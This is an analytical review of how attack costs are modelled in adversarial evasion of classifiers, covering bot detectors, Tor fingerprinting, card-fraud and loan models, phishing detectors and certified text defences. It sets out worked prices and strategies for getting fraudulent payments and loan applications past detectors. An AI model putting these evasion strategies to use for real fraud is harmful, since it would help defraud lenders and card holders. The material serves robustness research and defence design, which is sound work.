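Kulynych and colleagues describe the totals as lower bounds on what the attacker would pay, because they include only the cost of reaching the bottom of the next range. The totals may also be too low because some features are averages per tweet. Adding one like per tweet to an account with 50 tweets takes 50 likes, or $1.25, but the paper doesn't say whether the calculation multiplies by the number of tweets. Buying more tweets would also lower the average number of likes per tweet, but the search changes one feature at a time and doesn't account for this.

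The prices and the detector both date from 2018. *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (2026) studies detectors that use a language model to judge an account's profile and tweets. An attacker can try to mislead these detectors by writing instructions into the text, without having to buy any likes. Newer work still treats costs unevenly. *BotSSCL* (2024) measures the attacker's effort by the time spent searching for changes to seven features, while *RoBCtrl* (2025) criticises earlier attacks for ignoring differences between bots' budgets. Kireev and colleagues later built on the graph method in their experiments with costs in dollars.

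### Adding packets to hide a website visit

Kulynych and colleagues also used adversarial examples to protect people from a classifier. Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, encrypts its users' traffic, but someone watching the connection can still see how many packets of data travel in each direction and in what order. Website fingerprinting uses these patterns to guess which site a person is visiting.

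The target classifier was a non-linear model that decided, with 97.8% accuracy, whether a visit was to one of 90 censored websites. Its features were the total numbers of incoming and outgoing packets and 100 running totals taken at points along the visit. Kulynych and colleagues altered 577 recorded visits that the classifier had labelled as visits to the censored sites, each with fewer than 2,000 packets.

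The only allowed change was to insert a dummy packet, incoming or outgoing, between two existing ones. Each insertion had a cost of 1, so the total cost was the number of insertions. Counting makes more sense here than in the bot experiment, because Tor sends data in fixed-size units, so each dummy packet uses about the same bandwidth. But bandwidth isn't all that matters to the user. *Lightening the Load* (2025) measures added bandwidth and added time separately, and compares the bandwidth that defences need under a fixed limit on time.

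A*'s safe estimate didn't work here because the classifier's method of calculating running totals breaks the simple link between added packets and distance. Kulynych and colleagues instead used hill climbing guided by the classifier's confidence. It succeeded on every visit, adding 12 packets on average and at most 52. Visits averaged 1,750 packets, so the average addition was about 0.7%.

They call these results a tight upper bound on the minimum cost. Any successful attack gives an upper bound, but the experiment doesn't show that this one is tight. Without a lower bound or a search that guarantees the minimum, it isn't known whether six packets would have been enough where hill climbing used 12. The near-perfect results for hill climbing in the bot experiment don't show that the bound is tight here, since that classifier was linear and the search used a different score.

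Existing defences added up to 3,000 packets, and all but one of them succeeded on only 70–80% of visits. However, hill climbing had two large advantages over them, because it could query the exact classifier it had to fool and had the complete record of each visit before deciding where to insert packets. Someone browsing the web has to add packets before the rest of the page has arrived, and usually doesn't know which classifier is being used on their traffic. Kulynych and colleagues didn't test whether the altered visits would fool other classifiers, so the figure of 12 packets applies only to evading one known classifier after the whole visit has been recorded.

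## Card fraud and loan applications: a greedy attack that divides by cost

Uniform-cost search always finds the cheapest attack, but it may have to examine a huge number of altered records first. Kireev, Kulynych and colleagues kept the graph of possible records and its dollar prices but searched the graph greedily. Their program, Universal Greedy, works much like the greedy attacks on text, but divides the effect of each change by its price. They tested it on Twitter accounts, card payments and home-loan applications.

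### What a count leaves out

Kireev and colleagues compare their method with text attacks such as Greedy Attack, which search in a similar way but limit the number of words or sentences changed. They object that such a limit doesn't suit tabular data, because the columns hold different kinds of facts. For card fraud, they list three costs: $0.10 to make a payment appear to come from another type of device, $0.20 to use an email address at another domain, and $20 to get a different type of payment card.

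| Features changed | Lowest possible cost | Highest possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.10 | $20.00 |
| 2 | $0.30 | $20.20 |
| 3 | $20.30 | $20.30 |

A limit of one change would allow the new card for $20 but rule out changing both the device and the email for $0.30.

Many attacks on tabular data use distance measures from image research, which have a similar problem. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed 53 studies, 34 of which used a distance from the Lp norm family in the attack's objective. The L0 norm is the number of features changed, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any one feature. Switching a loan applicant from "employed" to "unemployed" has an L0 norm of 1, the lowest possible for any change, although it greatly changes the application. The review names one study that measured success by how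 much money the bank lost, and describes such measures as uncommon.

### A budget or a required profit

The simpler of the two goals that Kireev and colleagues define gives the attacker a fixed budget ε. The attacker looks for any feasible record x′ that gets the wrong label and satisfies

c(x, x′) ≤ ε

This budget is the same for a $10 payment as for a $1,000 one, so the attacker may spend more on a payment than it is worth. The second goal sets a minimum profit, τ, instead. If g(x′) is the gain from a successful attack, its utility has to satisfy

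g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ

If the changes don't affect the gain, this is the same as c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ, which gives each record its own budget. A fraudster who wants at least $10 profit can spend up to $190 disguising a $200 payment and up to $5 disguising a $15 payment, and won't attempt an $8 payment. Dalvi and colleagues' spammer also spent no more than an email was worth, but in their experiments every email was worth the same.

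The gain can also account for the risk of getting caught. Suppose a $200 payment carries a 5% chance of a $1,000 loss. The expected loss is $50, so the fraudster would count the gain as $150.

The gain is fixed in most of the experiments. In a separate test on card payments, the attacker could also raise the payment amount, at a cost of $1 per extra dollar. This hardly changed the results against ordinary classifiers, as would be expected when each increase adds as much to the cost as to the gain.

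### Confidence per dollar

Universal Greedy starts from the original record and looks at every record that differs from it in one feature. It ignores any that would exceed the budget and gives each of the others a score:

(f(t) − f(v)) / c(v, t)

Here v is the current record, t is the candidate, f is the classifier's confidence in the label the attacker wants, and c(v, t) is the cost of the change. The program moves to the candidate with the highest score and repeats until the label flips or no affordable changes remain.

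If every change costs the same, dividing by cost doesn't affect the ranking. The program then picks the change that raises confidence the most at each step, as a full greedy search on text does, and the budget becomes a limit on the number of changes.

This example uses the real price list for card fraud, but the effects on confidence are invented. A detector blocks a payment, and its confidence in "legitimate" has to rise by 0.20 for the payment to go through. For simplicity, the effects of the changes are additive.

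| Change | Price | Rise in confidence (invented) | Rise per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device type | $0.10 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| Email domain | $0.20 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Payment card | $20.00 | 0.30 | 0.015 |

The attack with the fewest changes is to change the card, since that one change is enough. Universal Greedy changes the device and then the email, which gives a total rise of 0.22 and costs $0.30.

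| Payment | Profit after changing the card | Profit after changing device and email |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | −$5.00 | $14.70 |
| $200 | $180.00 | $199.70 |
| $2,000 | $1,980.00 | $1,999.70 |

The difference is always $19.70. It decides whether the $15 payment is worth attacking, but it is only 1% of the $2,000 payment.

For the $15 payment, a spending limit would have been enough without dividing by price. A fraudster who always picked the largest rise but refused to spend more than $15 would also change the device and email. The division matters for the larger payments, where the fraudster can afford the card but doesn't need it.

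### Prices for accounts, payments and loans

| Data | Records | What the attacker can change | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter accounts | about 3,400 | tweets, replies, likes and retweets | number of followers |
| Card payments (IEEE-CIS) | about 600,000 | 3 features | amount of the payment |
| Home loans (Home Credit) | about 300,000 | 28 of 33 features | size of the loan |

The Twitter prices are the same as in the earlier bot experiment. The loan prices cover a much wider range:

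- $0.10 for details such as the day or hour of the application
- $1 for each extra dollar of income
- $10 for a new phone number
- $100 for a temporary change to official documents, such as transferring a car to the applicant
- $1,000 for a forged diploma or a permanent change in personal status
- $10,000 for one round of "credit piggybacking", in which someone with a good credit history shares their credit for a fee.

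Kireev and colleagues assume that each round of piggybacking moves the applicant's credit score, x, halfway to the maximum of 1. Raising it to x′ therefore costs

$10,000 × log₂[(1 − x) / (1 − x′)]

Raising the score from 0.5 to 0.75 changes one feature, takes one round and costs $10,000. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.875 also changes only one feature, but takes two rounds and costs $20,000. The same 0.05 increase costs about $1,500 when the score starts at 0.5 and $10,000 when it starts at 0.9.

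The target classifiers were logistic regression, XGBoost (which combines many small decision trees), and TabNet (a neural network designed for tables). The attacker could query them and see their confidence scores but not their parameters.

### Success and profit

The table shows how often Universal Greedy succeeded, averaged over the three classifiers. In the "break even" column, the attacker could spend up to the gain from each record.

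| Data | Smaller budget | Larger budget | Break even | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | 45.3% ($10) | 56.6% ($30) | 56.2% | 68.2% |
| Twitter accounts | 80.2% ($1,000) | 85.4% ($10,000) | 21.6% | 87.0% |

For card payments, a $10 budget covers a new device and email but not a new card. The attack succeeds 45.3% of the time with this budget, and the changes cost no more than $0.30 per payment. Kireev and colleagues also tested budgets of $1 and $3, which cover the same changes. A $30 budget also covers a new card, which raises the success rate by 11 points. The budgets therefore test only the effect of letting the fraudster change the card.

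The 68.2% success rate with no spending limit is inconsistent with the listed prices. Changing everything costs $20.30, so a fraudster with unlimited money should do no better than one with $30. Success with no limit was 56.0% and 56.5% in beam searches that kept 10 and 100 candidates at each step, about the same as with $30. The paper reports that success was equal to within a percentage point for every beam size, which is true of every figure except the 68.2%.

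On Twitter, requiring attacks to break even cut their success rate from 87.0% to 21.6%, so about three quarters of the accounts that the program could disguise would have cost more to disguise than they were worth. This result depends heavily on how the experiment values an account, because subtracting dollar costs from the number of followers treats each follower as worth $1. The requirement made little difference for card payments, because most were worth more than the changes cost.

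The average profit from a successful attack on card payments was between about $10 and $125, depending on the classifier. TabNet was the most profitable target, and the attack could get nearly every payment in the test data past it. Since the changes cost at most $20.30, most of the $125 is the value of the payment. When the attacker required a high enough minimum profit, the average reached about $200 against TabNet and XGBoost, presumably because the attacker skipped smaller payments. The success rate against logistic regression was at least 50 percentage points lower than against TabNet, but logistic regression was also only 62% accurate on a task where guessing gives 50%.

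For home loans, the average profit was between $400,000 and $600,000. These figures count the whole loan as gain, as if the applicant never meant to repay it. An applicant who does repay gains much less. The budgets went up to only $10,000, so the attack could cost only a small part of any loan's value.

Kireev and colleagues also compared Universal Greedy with projected gradient descent, a standard attack on images that moves all the features at once along the gradient, then brings the result back within the budget. They adapted it to handle categories and prices, and ran it only against TabNet because it needs gradients, which XGBoost's decision trees don't provide. Universal Greedy succeeded more often and at lower cost. They warn that the comparison isn't like for like. It also can't show whether using prices helps, since both methods used them. Gradient methods are also poorly suited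 to features such as card type, which have no intermediate values.

To see how much a greedy search overspends, they ran uniform-cost search, which finds the cheapest attack, on the same payments. Against TabNet, Universal Greedy's attacks cost 1.03 times the minimum on average. Across all three classifiers, the median was exactly the minimum and the mean was 1.8 times the minimum, but a few attacks cost more than 100 times the minimum.

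Given the price list, and assuming the fraudster pays once for each feature, the ratio in those extreme cases can exceed 100 only if changing the device or the email alone would have been enough and the program bought a card anyway. Suppose that changing the email raises confidence by 0.22, enough to flip the label, and changing the device raises it by 0.12. The device gives a rise of 1.2 per dollar and the email 1.1, so the program changes the device first. If the detector has learned to associate the new device and the new email together with fraud, changing the email now lowers confidence. The program then buys a card and pays $20.10 in total, when changing only the email would have flipped the label for $0.20.

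In this example, the program had already queried the detector about the new email in its first round. The published algorithm misses that result because it checks for success only after choosing a change. An attacker could avoid this mistake without extra queries by recording the lowest-cost success so far.

### The missing test of counting

None of these experiments includes the same attack with every price set to 1, so they don't test the argument against counting changes. Kireev and colleagues compare four ways of scoring changes: their own, A*, one based on the remaining budget, and one that divides the confidence itself, instead of its rise, by the price. All four take prices into account, as does the gradient attack. With a $10 budget for card payments, two of the four rules succeeded 45.3% of the time and the other two 42.4%.

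A direct test would run greedy search with equal prices and then add up what its attacks cost in dollars. On card payments with a $10 limit, the results would probably be much the same, since neither version could change the card. With a $30 limit, both could change everything, so their success rates might be close too. The main difference would be that each success could cost up to $20 more with equal prices. How often that happened would depend on how often changing the card has the largest effect on confidence, and the paper doesn't report that.

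*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing the case where every change takes equal effort, though that wasn't its purpose. The study used data on 11,055 websites with 30 features, each classed as suspicious, neutral or legitimate. It measured changes in units of effort, where one unit is something a phisher can do within a day. Moving a surface feature, such as the page's links or its security certificate, one step towards "legitimate" takes 1 unit. A step takes 3 units for features such as the length of the domain's registration, and 4 for features that take weeks to change, such as the domain's age or traffic.

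The lowest-cost successful attack had a median cost of 2 units against each of four classifiers, and three surface features accounted for 82% to 96% of the changes. Greedy search also came close to the minimum cost. With only 50 queries, the share of sites it failed to disguise at a cost of 2 units was at most eight percentage points above the share that no attack could disguise at that cost.

Allagan and colleagues conclude that robustness depends more on the prices of the features than on the choice of classifier. But they also attacked a classifier built from decision trees after raising the price of surface features to four times the usual level. Each step in a surface feature then cost 4, the same as a step in a domain's age or traffic and slightly more than one in the middle group. The attacks still mainly changed the same three features, and the median cost rose exactly fourfold, to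 8. This suggests that the attacks targeted those features mainly because the classifier relied on them, not because of their low prices.

Counting steps would therefore have identified much the same weak points in this phishing detector. An attacker who counts steps chooses a different attack from one who considers prices when the most effective change is also expensive, like the card in the invented example.

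### When the best value uses up the budget

Choosing the change with the best value for money can give a far worse result than necessary under a fixed budget. Suppose an attacker has $100 and two possible changes. One costs $1 and raises confidence by 0.02, and the other costs $100 and raises it by 0.90. The rise per dollar is 0.020 for the first and 0.009 for the second, so Universal Greedy picks the first. The attacker then has $99 left and can't afford the second, so confidence rises by only 0.02 instead of 0.90.

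Ignoring prices can be just as bad. Suppose the budget is $100, one change costs $100 and adds 0.10, and ten others cost $10 each and add 0.08 each. A search that picks the largest rise buys the first change and gains 0.10, when the other ten would have added 0.80 in total. *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026) notes that such a search can do arbitrarily badly. Dividing by price doesn't solve the problem. According to *A Refined Analysis of Submodular Greedy* (2021), greedy search under a budget can't guarantee any fixed share of the best result, even with diminishing returns. With equal prices, it guarantees 63% of the best result.

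The standard remedy is to run the search by value for money, find the best single change within the budget, and keep whichever result is better. In the first example, this returns the $100 change. Baliga, Xie and Byju (2026) prove in *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization has approximation ratio exactly β\*≈0.42944* that, if changes have diminishing returns, the combined method achieves at least about 43% of the best possible rise. In the worst cases, the best attack consists of two large changes, but the search first picks many cheap ones, which reduce the value of the large ones and use up the budget until neither fits.

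Kireev and colleagues based their score on methods of this kind but left out the comparison with the best single change. Adding it would need no extra queries, because the program already tests every single change within the budget in its first round. But 43% of the best rise may not flip the label, and the guarantee requires diminishing returns, which Liu and colleagues hardly ever found in text classifiers.

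The card payments could hardly have revealed this weakness. With $10 the attacker can't afford the card, and with $30 the attacker can afford everything. A cheap change makes the card unaffordable only if the budget is between $20.00 and $20.29. Loan applications would be a better test because they have many more features and a wider range of prices. With a $10,000 budget, paying $0.10 to change the hour of the application would leave too little for a full round of piggybacking. But the published comparison with the minimum cost is for card payments.

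### Guessed prices and linked features

Kireev and colleagues took the prices of cards and phone numbers from illegal online markets, but others are guesses, such as the $0.10 for a new device type, which they chose to represent a small effort. Large errors in these prices may not change the order in which Universal Greedy makes changes. In the worked example, it would choose the card before the email only if the card cost less than $0.60. Profits on small payments are more sensitive to price errors, since a card at $10 would make even the one-change attack on the $15 payment profitable.

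Adding up separate prices also assumes that the attacker can change each feature independently. Kireev and colleagues say they avoided features that depend on each other, but their loan data seems to include some. Three of the features record whether the applicant's registered region differs from the region where they live, whether it differs from the region where they work, and whether those last two differ from each other. If the applicant lives and works in their registered region, all three answers have to be "no", so a program that changes one answer for $100 creates an applicant who can't exist. A single false address, though, might change several answers at once for less than $100 each.

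A fraudster may also change several features with one purchase. A new card has its own issuing bank and payment history, so buying it can change many features besides the card type. The price list can't represent this because it lists a separate price for each feature.

In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured how links between features affect attacks. In their data from the lender Lending Club, for example, the monthly instalment has to match the loan's size, interest rate and length. They attacked a neural network in three ways and counted the successful attacks that produced valid records. The test sets had about 26,800 loans and 11,800 card payments, and the figures are averages over three runs.

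| Attack | Lending Club loans | IEEE-CIS card payments |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the rules, then discards invalid records | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Repairs the record after every step | 2,071.0 | 93.7 |
| Also changes only what the attacker controls | 2,832.3 | 4.3 |

Links between features did little to protect the loan classifier once the attack took them into account. Attacks on the card fraud classifier mostly failed when the fraudster could change only some of the features. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's reliance on features the fraudster can't control.

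The 4.3 successes are hard to reconcile with the attack on TabNet, which got nearly every payment through on data from the same source. The two studies use different classifiers, but their different limits on the attacker probably matter more. Zeng and colleagues let each feature move by at most 0.1 on a scale where a category is either 0 or 1, and then round to the nearest category. As they describe the procedure, a payment can never switch to another card type or email domain, so their limit rules out a change that costs $0.20 on the other study's price list. They describe the limit as a stress test rather than a model of the attacker's costs, and call for future tests that set budgets in money.

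Other recent work also measures distance instead of cost. *TabAttackBench* (2025) scores attacks on how well they work and how hard they are to notice. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses a loan applicant as its example but limits the attack to a fixed distance. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) lets the attacker change every feature of network traffic, and warns that the altered records may not match any traffic that could really occur. In one of its tests, the attack fooled XGBoost 64.7% of the time, compared with 26.1% for random changes within the same limit.

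In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) consider it a drawback that the method used for card payments and loans requires setting prices by hand. Their own program limits how far each feature can move relative to its range, then reduces the number of features changed. It also uses the data to learn rules that link features. Its successful attacks changed 15–30% of the features on average.

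They then used the program's output as instructions for editing 11 real phishing websites by hand, and got about 55% of them past a detector. Instructions that changed fewer features were easier to carry out, because each extra feature meant another kind of edit that could conflict with the others. Adding the learned rules brought no further improvement. This is some of the best evidence for counting changes, although it comes from only 11 websites. When nobody knows how much effort each change takes and each one is a separate job, the number of changes can be a reasonable guide to the total work.

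Neither a count nor a price list includes the cost of finding the attack. Kireev and colleagues say their searches need thousands of queries to the target classifier. According to *FRAUD-RLA* (2025), card fraudsters don't get free trials, because the detection system treats every attempt as a real transaction. Suppose a fraudster makes 1,000 trial payments and loses a $20 card on one in every hundred. The search then costs $200, while the disguise it finds costs $0.30. The search might still be worthwhile if the disguise works on many payments, but not for a single payment of $15.

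## Defences against counts, costs and profit

To make a classifier harder to fool, a defender has to decide which changes to prepare for, and this amounts to choosing a cost function. Defences for text usually cover every swap from a fixed list of synonyms, sometimes with a limit on how many words are swapped. Defences for payments and loans can cover every change an attacker could afford or would find profitable.

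### A vote over random synonyms

Greedy attacks target the few words that affect a classifier most. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) reduces the influence of any single word. It makes many copies of a text, randomly replaces words in each copy with related ones, has the classifier label every copy, and returns the most common label.

The vote makes a proof possible. Suppose the program draws replacements for a word x from a set of related words, Pₓ. If an attacker swaps x for a synonym, the program draws from the synonym's set instead. The two sets overlap, so many of the random copies could have come from either text. Let qₓ be the smallest overlap between Pₓ and the set of any synonym of x, as a share of the set. If the attacker changes at most R words, each label's share of the vote can change by at most

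1 − q₁q₂…q_R

where the q's belong to the R words with the smallest overlaps. The leading label could lose that much while the runner-up gains as much, so the answer is safe if the lead is more than twice this amount.

For example, suppose 90% of the copies are labelled "positive" and 10% "negative". The lead is 80 points, so the product of the overlaps has to stay above 0.6. The attacker can't change the answer with nine swaps or fewer if every overlap is 95%, but the guarantee covers only two swaps if every overlap is 80%.

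Taking logarithms turns the product of overlaps into a sum of costs, one per word, as it did for the chances that replacements preserve the meaning. A word with 80% overlap then has more than four times the cost of one with 95%. However, the theorem reduces these costs to a count by assuming that the attacker changes the R most damaging words.

In the experiments, the attacker could change every word, so the only limit on the attack was the synonym table, which listed words whose counter-fitted vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. In a review of 200 words, the product of the overlaps stays high only if nearly all of them are at or very near 100%. An overlap is 100% when Pₓ contains every word that a chain of synonyms connects to x, because all the words in that group then share the same set. The maximum set size, K, therefore matters a great deal, as the results for a convolutional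 network on IMDB reviews show.

| K | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

Certified accuracy is the share of texts for which the program can guarantee the correct label against every allowed combination of swaps. Small sets of substitute words overlap too little, but large sets include words so different in meaning that the altered copies no longer preserve the sense of the review.

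With BERT and K = 100, Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of the IMDB reviews. TextFooler reduced undefended BERT's accuracy from 91% to 20.1%. On a collection of Amazon texts, the method certified only 24.92%, though this was more than the 14.00% certified by the best earlier method.

The guarantee holds however many queries the attacker sends, because it covers every text the attacker could produce from the table. It has a small chance of being wrong, because the program estimates the vote from a sample of copies. The defender must also run the classifier on every sampled copy of each text.

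The guarantee doesn't cover words outside the table. TextFooler accepts less similar neighbours, so it could use words that the defender's table leaves out. Ye and colleagues leave such attacks to future work, but suggest adding a marker for unknown words to every word's list of synonyms. The guarantee also doesn't cover inserted words, deleted words or rewritten sentences. The rewritten sentence in the dog-groomer review was three words shorter than the original, so no series of one-for-one swaps could produce it. If the table contains bad synonyms, a certified classifier keeps its label even when a swap reverses the meaning.

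### Limiting slope and curvature

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, measure changes by how far they move the word vectors. Suppose a set of swaps moves coordinate j of the input by δⱼ. Let Mᵢⱼ be the steepest rate at which the classifier's output i can change with that coordinate, and let Tᵢⱼₖ be the fastest rate at which coordinate k can change this slope. The output then changes by at most

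Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ |δⱼ| |δₖ|

The first sum adds a separate cost for each unit of movement. The second allows for changes that have more effect together than separately, such as replacing both "loan" and "mortgage" in the spam example. During training, the method penalises large values of both M and T.

The second sum can't strengthen the guarantee, though. M already limits the slope everywhere, so the first sum alone limits the total change, and adding a second sum that is never negative only loosens the limit. Any benefit from controlling curvature must come from how it changes the classifier during training.

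The abstract reports gains in "certified robust accuracy", but the experiments measure accuracy under three particular attacks, including PWWS. The attacks used 1,000 texts that the classifier had already labelled correctly, so the figures leave out texts it gets wrong without an attack. Multiplying the figures by the accuracy without attack gives a rough estimate for all texts. The table compares S-GBT with an earlier method that limits only the slope.

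| Data and classifier | Method | Accuracy without attack | Under PWWS, initially correct texts | Under PWWS, all texts (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | Slope only | 90.2% | 76.3% | 68.8% |
| IMDB, convolutional | S-GBT | 79.4% | 80.3% | 63.8% |
| IMDB, LSTM | Slope only | 89.6% | 76.8% | 68.8% |
| IMDB, LSTM | S-GBT | 88.4% | 86.1% | 76.1% |
| Yahoo! Answers, convolutional | Slope only | 72.8% | 66.2% | 48.2% |
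| Yahoo! Answers, convolutional | S-GBT | 63.3% | 88.6% | 56.1% |
| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | Slope only | 73.0% | 67.0% | 48.9% |
| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | S-GBT | 66.4% | 88.0% | 58.4% |

By this estimate, a convolutional network labels fewer IMDB reviews correctly with S-GBT than with the earlier method. In the other three cases, S-GBT gains between 7 and 10 points. The largest gain that Bouri and colleagues report is 23.4 points, for a different attack on the Yahoo! questions.

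Even the smaller gains may be overstated. In the published comparison, S-GBT often scores higher under attack than without one, but none of the older methods does. This may be because the figures for the older methods already count all texts. If so, S-GBT would do worse than the slope-only method in all four cases.

The method handles only swaps that keep the text the same length. It also has little effect on convolutional networks that use the common ReLU activation function, whose curvature is zero almost everywhere.

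### Training against affordable changes

For tabular data, Kireev and colleagues use adversarial training, in which a program looks for the most misleading change to each training record and then trains the classifier on the changed record. Their Universal Greedy attack needs too many queries for this, so they replace the set of records the attacker can afford with a continuous region that the program can search using gradients.

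The program represents a category as a list of zeros with a single 1, and lets these numbers take fractional values. Moving partway to another category costs the same fraction of the price of the cheapest switch. A new payment card costs $20, so moving halfway to another card type costs $10. For numeric features, increases and decreases can have different prices per unit.

The region contains every point whose total cost is within the budget. The program searches it with projected gradient descent, taking 20 steps for card payments. This method was also compared with Universal Greedy.

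This region includes every record the attacker could afford, but also many that can't exist. For example, the program can train on a record in which the card is half changed, because that fits a $10 budget, even though a fraudster can't buy a new card for $10. As published, the definition sets no separate limit on how far a feature can move. A $10 budget would let the program move the device type, which costs $0.10 to change, 100 times as far as a complete switch. Training budgets of $1, $3 and $10 may therefore produce different classifiers, although they cover the same real changes.

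Cost-bounded training gives every record the same budget, while utility-bounded training, like the matching attack, sets each record's budget to its gain minus the required profit τ. The most valuable records therefore get the most protection, and records whose gain is τ or less get no training budget.

### Is training better than hiding the features?

A defender can also remove every feature that the attacker can change. The resulting classifier is immune to these attacks, so adversarial training is worthwhile only if it gives better accuracy.

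| Classifier | Bot accounts | Card payments | Home loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.775 | 0.755 | 0.680 |
| All changeable features hidden | 0.773 | 0.685 | 0.556 |
| Random guessing | 0.566 | 0.500 | 0.501 |

Hiding the features barely lowers the classifier's accuracy on bot accounts, and Kireev and colleagues didn't test any further defence there. On loans, hiding them removes most of the classifier's advantage over guessing.

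Cost-bounded training worked against attackers with a fixed budget. They made substantial profits only when they spent more than the defender had assumed. On card payments, the training also helped against attackers who weighed cost against gain. But a classifier trained with a $30 budget lost so much accuracy that hiding the features worked better. This makes sense, since $30 covers every change the fraudster could make.

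On the loan data, cost-bounded training did little against profit-seeking attackers, and at some settings, including a budget of $4,000, it raised their utility. However, the published measure is average utility per successful attack, which can rise even if attackers earn less overall. Suppose attacks on loans of $200,000, $400,000 and $900,000 all succeed, for an average of $500,000 before costs. If training blocks only the smallest, the average rises to $650,000 while the total falls from $1.5 million to $1.3 million. Multiplying average utility by the success rate would show whether attackers earned more or less overall.

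Utility-bounded training lowered both attack success and the attacker's utility on card payments and loans. On loans, the effect was substantial even with τ at $800,000 or $1 million, and accuracy hardly changed. With τ at $1 million, attack success fell by 40%, although only loans above $1 million received any training budget. The classifier probably learned to rely less on changeable features in general, which would protect smaller loans too.

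Utility-bounded training consistently gave better protection against profit-seeking attackers for the same accuracy. Against attackers with a fixed budget, cost-bounded training was better for small budgets and utility-bounded training for the largest. Kireev and colleagues recommend utility-bounded training when the attacker's goal is unknown.

That version assumes the attacker can't change the gain. When fraudsters could also raise the payment amount, it still protected better than no defence, but stricter training no longer reliably improved protection.

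### Different limits for raising and lowering a feature

Kireev and colleagues' training needs gradients, so it can't protect decision trees, which many security systems use. A decision tree classifies a record through a series of tests, such as whether an account has posted more than 500 tweets. In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) set separate limits on how far an attacker can raise and lower each feature. For each threshold it tries in a test, the training program finds the records that an attacker could move across it and assigns each to the side that makes the test less accurate. It then chooses the threshold with the best result under these assignments.

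They applied this method to malicious links on Twitter, rating the cost of raising and of lowering each of 25 features as negligible, low, medium or high. A count of changes treats both directions alike. A spammer can easily post fewer tweets, but posting many more makes the account look suspicious. It is also expensive to spread a malicious page over more servers but cheap to use fewer.

The percentage in the table is how far the attacker may move a negligible-cost feature, as a share of that feature's full range. Under the priced limits, low-cost features may move half as far, medium-cost features a quarter as far and high-cost features not at all. The last column shows the average cost of the cheapest successful attack, on a scale that gives more weight to higher-cost features.

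| Limits used in training | Accuracy | False alarms | Cost of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.38% | 0.89% | 0.010 |
| Priced, 8% | 98.24% | 2.05% | 0.099 |
| Priced, 12% | 96.54% | 4.09% | 0.106 |
| Priced, 20% | 96.96% | 4.10% | 0.064 |
| Priced, 28% | 94.38% | 4.25% | 0.043 |
| Priced, 32% | 93.85% | 9.62% | 0.034 |
| Same for all features, 3% | 96.59% | 5.49% | 0.080 |
| Same for all features, 10% | 91.89% | 11.96% | 0.156 |

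Chen and colleagues highlight the 12% setting, which raises the attacker's cost to 10.6 times its level with no defence. Equal limits of 10% raise it to 15.6 times that level, but also wrongly flag 12% of harmless links. The priced limits are more accurate, and at 8% they beat the equal limits of 3% on all three measures. However, the classifiers with equal limits were trained with an older method, so prices may not explain the whole difference.

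Training against a count can make a model more vulnerable to other attacks. Chen and colleagues cite work by Kantchelian and colleagues in which trees trained to withstand attacks that change few features became weaker against attacks measured by the total size of the changes.

### Is a lower bound on prices enough?

Defenders rarely know what attackers pay. Kireev and colleagues reply that a lower bound on the prices is enough, because a classifier that is robust at the assumed prices is also robust when the real prices are higher. This holds for a given budget, since higher prices can only shrink the set of records the attacker can afford. But the classifier has to be robust on every record the attacker can afford at the assumed prices, and adversarial training doesn't prove that it is.

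In their experiments, attackers with $1,000 made high profits against a classifier trained for a budget of $10. Underestimating the budget by a factor of 100 is equivalent to overestimating every price by the same factor. The defender therefore needs a reliable upper bound on the attacker's budget as well as a lower bound on prices.

Assuming very low prices is safer but lowers accuracy. If every change were free, the defender could do no better than ignore all the changeable features, which leaves 0.556 accuracy on loans. For Twitter links, though, training against a stronger attacker made the classifier both less accurate and easier to evade. Widening the limits from 12% to 32%, which amounts to assuming lower prices, made the cheapest attack about two thirds cheaper. In their conclusion, Kireev and colleagues acknowledge that their defences depend on correct estimates of the attacker's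 goal, prices, budget and gains, and call for methods that still work when these estimates are wrong.

Low cost estimates cause another problem when honest people also change their features. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) studies people who change their data, at a cost, to get a favourable decision, whether or not they deserve it. Suppose that everyone who would default on a loan scores 50 or less, and everyone who would repay scores at least 55. The lender thinks applicants can add up to 10 points, so it sets the pass mark at 61. If it is right, everyone who would repay can pass and nobody else can. If adding points costs twice as much as the lender thinks, applicants can add only five. The lender still rejects everyone who would default, but it also rejects an applicant who would repay but starts at 55 and can reach only 60.

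The lower bound kept out the bad applicants, as Kireev and colleagues would expect, but it also made the classifier less accurate. This loss of accuracy matters more for loans than for card fraud, where honest customers seldom change their details to satisfy a detector.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also prove that, for any two different sets of costs, there is a population on which a classifier can be perfect under the first set but wrong half the time under the second. This population is a worst case, constructed to fit the difference between the two sets. But small errors in the costs can also seriously reduce accuracy when the two groups follow ordinary bell-shaped distributions, especially if there are many features.

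Errors in the lowest prices matter most. With a linear classifier and additive prices, the most an attacker can change the score is the budget multiplied by the largest ratio of weight to price, the same ratio that Lowd and Meek's spammer uses. If a feature costs $0.05 per unit instead of $0.10, the attacker can move it twice as far for the same money. The same five-cent error in a $20 price changes that distance by only about 0.25%. In the card-fraud price list, the lowest price, for a new device type, is also a guess.

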